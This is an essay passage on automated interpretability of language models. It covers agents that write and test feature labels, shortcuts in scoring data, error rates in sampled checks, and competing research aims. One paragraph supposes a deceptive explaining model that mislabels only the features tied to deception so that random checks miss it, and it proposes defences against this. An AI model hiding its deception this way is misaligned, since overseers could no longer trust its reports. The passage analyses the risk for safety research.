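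Newer systems check for such mistakes themselves. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposes several competing explanations, writes texts to tell them apart, and revises the explanations after each test. The paper reports better explanations than a single attempt produces, both for ordinary language models and for units in models whose weights are mostly zero. The agent also records its tests, so a person can see why it preferred one explanation.

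*SAGE* (2025) describes another such agent and compares its explanations with those on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for features. The language model GPT-5 wrote both sets from the same example texts, so a difference in quality should reflect the method. But the test covered only ten features from each layer studied, and a large model may have millions.

The scoring data can also contain shortcuts. If the active word is in the middle of most passages, for example, the second model could predict the activity from position alone, and a useless label would score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* controls for this by training the same scoring model with the explanation left blank. If the model predicts about as well without the explanation, the score is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

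A person can check the explaining model's labels by testing them on new text, without understanding the model itself. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a person who checked a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. At five minutes per label, this would take 25 hours. But for a model with 30 million features, a 1% error rate would still mean 300,000 wrong labels.

Random samples also offer little protection if the mistakes are concentrated in the few labels that matter most. A deceptive explaining model might label nearly every feature accurately and mislabel only those involved in deception. People could guard against this by comparing explanations from unrelated models, or by training a harmful habit into a test model and checking whether the explaining model reports it. They would also have to test explanations of how features work together, since correct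 labels for individual features don't explain the whole system.

### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers disagree about how much of this understanding people need. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set an ambitious target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and compared this to developers giving a model a brain scan before releasing it.

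Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with a model's large-scale properties. They judge methods largely by whether people can use them to predict or change the model's behaviour, even if nobody can explain the circuits underneath.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction in 2025. It reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try simple methods first.

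Researchers have continued in both directions in 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues still aim to account for all of a network's weights, while Anthropic researchers studying a shared workspace read a small part of a model's activity that seems especially informative.

The right aim depends on what people want to claim about a model. They may need only one reliable signal to catch a particular kind of lie, and the pragmatic approach is probably the quickest way to find it. To claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies, they have to account for nearly everything in it that could matter, and even Amodei's target falls short of that. If a model has ten separate harmful tendencies and a test has a 90% chance of detecting each one, the chance that the test misses at least one is about 65%.
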